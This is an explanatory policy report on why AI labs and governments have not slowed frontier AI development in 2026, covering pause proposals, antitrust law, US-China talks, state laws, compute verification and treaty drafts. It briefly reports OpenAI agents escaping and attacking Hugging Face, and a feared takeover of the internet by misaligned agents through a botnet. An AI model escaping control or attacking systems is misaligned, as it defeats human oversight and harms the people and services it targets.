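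The study set a fairly low bar for a catastrophe, so these numbers are less frightening than they sound. More than a million deaths would count, but so would financial losses of more than $100 billion, and Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists in AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that specialists in a subject often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do.

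Even a moderate risk adds up in a rivalry that lasts for decades. If racing has a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe in every five-year period, the chance of at least one catastrophe within 20 years is about 52%. The risk could fall if people learn to manage the danger, or rise if the models become too capable for the safeguards.

The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them. They considered the companies that supply computing power and data among the least vulnerable. The people who would suffer most from a long race are therefore mostly not the ones who set its pace.

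## Why companies have not slowed down together

Several of the people who set the pace of AI development said in 2026 that it was too fast. Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, September and November, and the heads of its main American rivals agreed within hours of its September call. Some companies have since slowed parts of their work, but each set its own terms, and none has publicly made a binding agreement with a rival to slow down.

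### From June to November

Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, its June essay on recursive self-improvement, that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. In a passage quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic says it expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms. OpenAI took a different position that week, saying that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments should make the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

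In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) argued for acting sooner because AI was speeding up its own development across the industry and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

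OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that day and said his company would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who rents a lot of data center capacity to Anthropic, wrote "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, agreed too. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter.

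Amodei's second essay, on November 30, moved from coordination between companies to legislation. The table separates what people asked for from what anyone promised.

| Date | Proposal | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| June | A verified pause by leading labs in several countries | None, though Anthropic "expected" to join one |
| July | Government support for slowing automated AI development worldwide | None by the companies |
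| September 12 | Outside evaluators inside every lab, then limits on speed in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments | Evaluators only, by Anthropic and then OpenAI |
| November 30 | A US law requiring risk assessments, testing, evaluators, a limit on AI improving AI, and safety that keeps up with capability | A delay and other voluntary steps by Anthropic |

### What counts as slow?

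In June, Anthropic discussed pausing development. By September, Amodei was writing that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. In November, he called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". An executive could sincerely agree with him and still not know how much to slow down.

A company can also slow one part of its work and keep the rest going. It can delay a release but still use the model for research, or delay pretraining but continue the later stages of training, which produced nearly all of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

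Amodei's most precise proposal is a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment, according to Parekh. Safety and security staff can use the model during the wait.

Such a wait delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. In a hypothetical example, a developer takes 90 days to build each model if its researchers can use the latest one from the start. They work 1.5 times as fast with the latest model as with the previous one.

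| Waiting period | Time to build the next model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | None |
| 14 days | About 95 days | About 5 days |
| 60 days | 110 days | 20 days |
| 90 days | 120 days | 30 days |

If the latest model doubled their speed instead, the delays would be 7, 30 and 45 days. The rule therefore restrains a company most when AI contributes most to its research, which is what Amodei wants. But someone would have to decide which models count as much more capable, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements.

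### Checking on rivals, and the cost of going first

Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators can see more, but rivals learn only what the evaluators publish. A company that redacts its rate of progress to protect its secrets also withholds the number its rivals need to check whether it is slowing down as promised.

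Pausing first looks risky to a lab that has no good way to check whether its rivals have paused too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks this was because no lab could be confident that the others would follow. Each lab may also think it is more careful than its rivals and conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going.

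Amodei objects to the 2023 letter for a different reason. He says models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, so a pause would have given researchers little to do. He thinks today's models are good enough to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has since shown that one company can slow down first for a short time. He called its six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If he is right about those gaps, one company could wait six weeks without falling too far behind, but probably not a year.

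### Companies outside the agreement

None of the executives who backed Amodei in September runs a Chinese company. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay, and Nvidia profits from selling chips to everyone in the race. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called the agreement between the major labs rare but warned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

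Amodei wants pacing to preserve the American lead over China, which limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves. Their total delay can't exceed the lead, however they spread it out. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and Chinese companies carry on at the same speed as before. If the American companies stop completely, the lead is gone in nine months. If they go at half speed, it lasts 18 months, but they make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so they have still delayed their models by only nine months.

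Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, which is mostly less than the "year or two" he hopes to gain. They may be able to slow down for longer than their lead suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down somewhat if those models stopped improving. Amodei also wants tighter export controls, which could lengthen the lead. If these don't provide enough time, China would need to slow down too.

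### What investors want

Investors may be less opposed to a slowdown than the companies' spending suggests. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Anyone who bought shares on that basis would expect fast growth. But Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch.

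Slowing down together could even be profitable. The companies would spend less on training, and customers would keep paying because no rival had anything better to offer. Shareholders might like this reduced competition, but customers and antitrust lawyers would not.

### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms, an approach called the *rule of reason*. But some agreements, usually including those to limit output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a court could treat a joint pause the same way, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and sell products.

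Safety might not be a good defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be kinder to a pause in AI, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not part of any deal. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm.

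The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause:

- If each company decides for itself, the risk is small, because there is no agreement.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still holds back another company's products.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with one another, the risk is greatest.

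Commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause work. They also make it look illegal under antitrust law, because they are evidence that competitors have made an agreement.

Amodei therefore asked the government to mediate talks between the labs, or at least to allow them through a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. Both can be right, because a company can test its models, let in outside evaluators and delay its own releases without anyone's permission, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with a rival on release dates or the pace of development.

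That risk became concrete on September 18, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They claim that the executives' public statements on September 12 amounted to an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. They also cite the July letter as a sign that the companies began coordinating earlier. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

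The subscribers' case looks difficult. Several executives praised the same essay, but that does not mean they promised one another to go slower. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, and the companies have kept releasing better models. Still, even an unsuccessful suit could make a company more careful about what its executives say to rivals.

Felstead opposes a general exemption from antitrust law for AI labs, but he thinks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could help by issuing guidelines on when a pause should be judged under the rule of reason rather than treated as illegal per se. Guidelines would not fully protect the companies, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. He considers a law from Congress the cleanest solution, since companies that obey a legal limit are not conspiring. This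 is a strong argument for Amodei's turn to legislation in November.

### "So you can form a cartel"

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still chair of the president's council of science advisers, thinks the companies don't need the government's help to slow down. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he told the two companies that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. But he told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed having a system of government approval replace product liability, which lets people sue a company whose product harms them. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

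Sacks has a point about the steps each company could take alone. No antitrust law prevented Anthropic from delaying its next model in September instead of November. But the Sherman Act may forbid rivals from agreeing not to build something. Liability also works poorly against the largest dangers, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

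Other critics suspect *regulatory capture*, in which rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. In October, Sacks attacked a bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill counts any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. Sacks said it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

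He is probably right that a fixed line would catch more startups as computing gets cheaper. But there is a safety reason for a low line. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months, and a higher line would miss it. Measuring capability directly would avoid this problem, and Amodei's November proposals do so to some extent. The proposals would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, let states pass stricter laws, and leave companies open to lawsuits. An incumbent that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for those terms.

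The suspicion is harder to dismiss for export controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and for any limit on the pace of AI development that takes effect while Anthropic is ahead. Such a limit can benefit the public and still preserve the companies' ranking.

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks why a chief executive should be designing the rules. He notes that bank supervisors, Amodei's model for embedded evaluators, have power because the government requires banks to admit them. Without such a requirement, he expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also doubts that evaluators will stay independent if they sit beside Anthropic employees who earn several times as much, since many evaluators will eventually apply for jobs there.

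Anthropic has addressed part of this by giving up any veto over METR's reports, but it can still end the arrangement. Amodei's proposed law would let government testers or licensed third parties block both releases and internal training, which is much of what Karpf wants. Karpf's question about who should decide would remain, because Congress would be working from an outline written by the head of a company it would regulate.

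### What the companies have done

Anthropic has made the clearest sacrifice. It postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, and said no incident had forced the delay. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters to catch misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved from its core capability teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

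But these steps came late. Anthropic announced them less than two weeks after its shares began trading and three weeks after it introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It calls the steps experiments, so it can drop them.

OpenAI has paused training twice, both times after its agents escaped, so the pauses show little about whether it would slow down just because its rivals did. It has since released the model it delayed.

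Google released four models in the seven weeks to November 18. On November 29, the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit how fast AI can improve AI, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's recent leap. Musk's SpaceX has been planning to increase its AI computing more than sevenfold by 2027. Some of that capacity will serve customers, including other AI companies, but SpaceX would be unlikely to invest this much if it expected the whole industry to slow down.

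Even Anthropic's delay is small compared with how much AI development has accelerated. If METR is right that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, it could stop all its research for six weeks and still make almost 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it used to. To return to its old pace, it would have to stop for half of every year.

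## Why governments have not agreed on limits

A law can bind rivals who do not trust each other, but neither American nor Chinese law binds both Anthropic and DeepSeek. Limiting the whole race would require both governments to act. Presidents Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. They agreed to hold talks and to warn each other about accidents, but they set no limit on how capable AI may become or how fast.

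### Talks without limits

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments created a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term. China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

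The White House did not want its talks with China to lead to much more. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The incident channel could still prevent a disaster, because a government could use it to ask whether an attack by AI agents was an accident before retaliating. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. But neither the United States nor China has said publicly what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Governments also can't report attacks they don't know about, and in July even OpenAI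 was slow to recognize that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward Trump told NBC that both leaders favored at least minimum guardrails on AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He had been just as vague in May. When reporters asked what kind of guardrails he had discussed with Xi, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time" (The Star, *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, 2026).

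In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, attributes only one sentence on AI to Xi.

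| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Guardrails (November) | Both leaders want a minimum, which they did not define | No mention |
| Humans in military decisions (November) | Agreed for major operations | No mention, but Xi wants AI to stay under human control |

Chinese summaries of such meetings are often short, so the omission does not show that Bessent was wrong. But when Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments announced it. A government can more easily back out of a promise that only the other side has published.

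Even a firm promise about military decisions would not slow AI development. A limit on development would bar both countries from something, such as training a model above a certain size, and give each a way to check that the other was complying. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times. Such an exchange would be useful, but each government would still decide for itself what to do with the test results.

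### Two hostile answers to the slowdown call

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown the day after it appeared. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" "bringing up things that won't happen". He then wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as reported in *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026).

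After Xi's visit, Trump compared the fear of AI to other "hoaxes", which he says include climate change. He also explained why he did not want to cooperate with China on AI: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Trump was arguing both that the danger is exaggerated and that a pause would waste an American lead. Better verification could reassure a president who feared that China would cheat, but it would not persuade one who thinks there is no serious danger and expects to win.

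Beijing was hostile for a different reason. It called the executives' warnings "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026). Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and he wanted to preserve the American lead. Beijing could therefore reasonably see his proposal as a plan to slow everyone down while keeping China behind.

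Chinese officials say they want to cooperate. The Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, has called AI a "new frontier" for working with the United States, according to *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026). Beijing has offered joint work on safety and governance, but it has not proposed a ceiling on its own companies' models.

Other disputes make agreement harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip restrictions again. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), neither country can easily call for restraint in AI hacking while both are testing what frontier models could do in cyberattacks, perhaps against each other.

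### Money, voters and slow legislatures

The AI industry also spends heavily on American politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to fight what it considers excessive AI regulation. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's main AI safety law. But the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

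Voters object to many things about AI, but mostly not to its capabilities. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans and 54% of Republicans opposed a new data center in their community. In the 2026 midterm campaigns, candidates of both parties talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). A legislator can respond to all three without limiting how powerful models become. Local opposition to data centers may still slow the growth of computing power, though a blocked project can move to another state or country.

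Legislation also takes time. Illinois's governor signed an AI law in July 2026, but the independent audits it requires do not begin until 2028. In those 17 months or more, developers working at the pace METR estimates for Anthropic could make progress that would previously have taken three years.

### What the state laws require

The United States has no federal limit, and the main American rules for frontier developers come from New York, California and Illinois. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) supplies the details of the New York and California laws below, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) supplies those of the Illinois audits.

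| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

These laws require companies to explain how they manage danger, but let them decide how much danger is acceptable. California requires each large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer writes that framework itself. If the framework allows the company to lower its safeguards when a rival does, it can do so legally. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company the law covers.

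California's 2025 law also counts a model as "frontier" only if its training took more than 10^26 operations. That threshold seemed likely to cover the most dangerous models when the law passed, but most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it.

An earlier, stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Even a strict state law would have limited reach, because a U.S. state cannot make a treaty with China.

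The state laws are still useful for enforcing a later limit. Inspectors would need incident reports, independent auditors and protected whistleblowers, and the states are starting to provide all three. But Trump opposes having different AI rules in each state, and in December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI decided few votes but that strong AI legislation is now much more likely. The AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favor safety rules did well, so legislators may conclude that they can survive the industry's opposition.

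Democrats would still need Trump's signature to pass a binding limit, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. A formal treaty with China would need two-thirds of the Senate. Any binding limit before 2029 therefore depends on Trump changing his mind or many Republicans breaking with him. In the meantime, Democrats can hold hearings and subpoena documents, which could reveal some of the evidence that companies have redacted.

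Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most ambitious bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would reach systems people already use. Supporters can answer that a ban that covered only finished superintelligence would come too late, but the objection shows how hard it is to define in law where the danger begins.

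In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That is closer to what Amodei wants, though he would limit the practice rather than forbid it. A ban or a limit would bind only American developers unless China adopted something similar.

### How one country could check on another

Even if both governments wanted a limit, each would need some confidence that the other was keeping to it. Verification is supposed to provide that confidence.

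Inspectors would start by finding the chips. This is easier because a few companies design nearly all advanced AI chips and a few factories make them. Governments could count new chips as they leave the factory and record every sale. A trusted server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

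Inspectors would then have to learn what the known chips are doing. A data center could keep a sealed record of its work, and inspectors could rerun random pieces to see whether the results match. They would do this on a closed computer that both sides trust, so that nobody could steal the models. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The method fails if the operator leaves some chips out of the records. It can also be hard to tell training from ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time answering questions, as it does for customers.

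A country might also build a secret data center. Satellite images may not reveal one with the roughly 40,000 chips needed for a month-long training run of 10^26 operations, since a large factory can use as much power. But people have to buy the cooling equipment, connect the electricity and run the data center, and any of them could reveal it. Iran built a secret uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, and Western intelligence agencies found it before it began operating in 2011, but they may not always find secret sites in time.

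Algorithms are the hardest thing to limit. A researcher can have a valuable idea anywhere and carry it across a border in their head. At the recent pace of algorithmic progress, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^24 in about two and a half years. A compute cap fixed at 10^24 would delay that model only that long, unless governments lowered the cap or slowed the research.

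The 1972 treaty on biological weapons banned work that can be done in ordinary laboratories, but it included no inspections. The Soviet Union went on to build a secret weapons program that employed tens of thousands of people. AI research may be somewhat easier to restrain, because controlling chips also limits the experiments needed to develop new algorithms, though nobody knows how much that would slow their development.

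### A halt: the institute's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

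The limit on undeclared chips is low enough to make the ceiling hard to reach in secret. Sixteen undeclared chips would need about two years to reach it, even if each performed 10^15 useful operations per second, which is generous for an H100. The draft also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using many of today's AI systems.

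One objection is that the draft's limits are far too strict. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 20 times as many operations as the draft allows, and a university department can own more than 16 chips. If superintelligence is further away than the institute thinks, or easier to align, the world would give up new medicines and much else for little benefit. A defender can reply that the ceiling has to be low because algorithms improve, and that governments can raise it later but cannot undo a loss of control. That reply is more convincing to people who think a loss of control is likely, so the draft will mostly appeal to those who already share the institute's fears.

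The research ban raises a second problem because it asks governments to police ideas, which free countries do reluctantly and badly. Defenders can say that the ban need not stop everyone, since a few thousand people at a few companies do most frontier research, and governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. AI agents complicate this, because a developer could give the forbidden work to copies of an existing model, which nobody can interview. Those copies would still need chips, so inspectors could look for the work there, but they would have to monitor what permitted models are doing as well as what companies are training.

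Enforcement is the most dangerous part of the treaty. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could disable a prohibited project, even in a country that had not joined. Critics can fairly say that this risks the war the treaty is meant to prevent. The best answer is that states may sabotage one another's projects anyway, and a published ceiling would give them a clearer line than guesses about who is close to superintelligence. The draft acknowledges that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

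### A managed delay: AI 2040

In *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan relies on audited sites, and the group expects it to cover about 98.5% of the world's AI chips.

| | The institute's draft | AI 2040: Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A halt until development is safe, possibly for decades | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 |
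| Main control | Ceilings on training, and a ban on dangerous research | Audited sites |
| Chips outside the system | Clusters of up to 16 H100s | About 1.5% of all chips |

If the world had 20 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would leave 300,000 outside the system, enough for seven secret training runs of 10^26 operations at once. However, the missing chips would probably belong to many owners. They would be most dangerous if someone gathered tens of thousands of them in one place, but that would also make them easier to detect. They would also wear out, and a cheater could not easily replace them if inspectors controlled new production. A hidden project would be far smaller than the audited ones. These points become less reassuring as algorithms improve, because each hidden chip can then achieve more.

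The plan would also have to last a long time. An agreement that began in 2027 would have to survive three American presidential elections before 2040. With a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an even chance of lasting that long. If data centers had kept growing in the meantime, a collapse would start a new race with far more computing power than companies have today.

If Kokotajlo is right that aligning a superintelligence would take more than a year, a delay that collapsed after only five years could still be very valuable, provided researchers used the time well. The end date matters less than whether anyone can show by then that the next step is safe. If the evidence were still poor in 2039, governments would need to be able to extend the delay, and the country that expected to benefit most from its ending in 2040 might refuse.

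A government that fears misalignment most would prefer the institute's ceilings, which leave less for auditors to judge. One that wants to keep more of AI's benefits would find a managed delay easier to accept, but it would have to trust the auditors more. Neither proposal can do much about a president who doesn't want to slow down.

### Three nuclear negotiations

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The authority could inspect any country, and no country could veto punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working.

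The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the United States to destroy its weapons first, and it rejected the inspections and the loss of its veto. In Moscow's view, the plan would have stopped Soviet research while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge. Many historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan, because his own bomb project was well under way, so better terms might not have led to an agreement. Still, an AI agreement that froze an American lead would give China the same reason to object.

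The superpowers did agree on a limit in 1963, when they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and the public was worried about radioactive fallout. After years of fruitless talks, negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in under two weeks by leaving out underground tests, which neither side could reliably detect without inspectors on the other's territory.

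This made the treaty easy to check but left a large gap, and both countries moved their tests underground and kept improving their weapons. An AI treaty that covered only very large data centers might have the same weakness, because AI could still improve through better algorithms.

In 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted the kind of inspections his predecessors had refused. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles, and each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet Union had more of these missiles and destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. Gorbachev's desire to end an expensive arms race mattered more than which country was ahead.

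The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty kept a whole class of missiles out of the American and Russian arsenals for decades, and inspectors made that possible by spending 13 years at the gates of missile factories. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Computations are harder to count than missiles, and neither Trump nor Xi has publicly offered the other's inspectors similar access to a data center.
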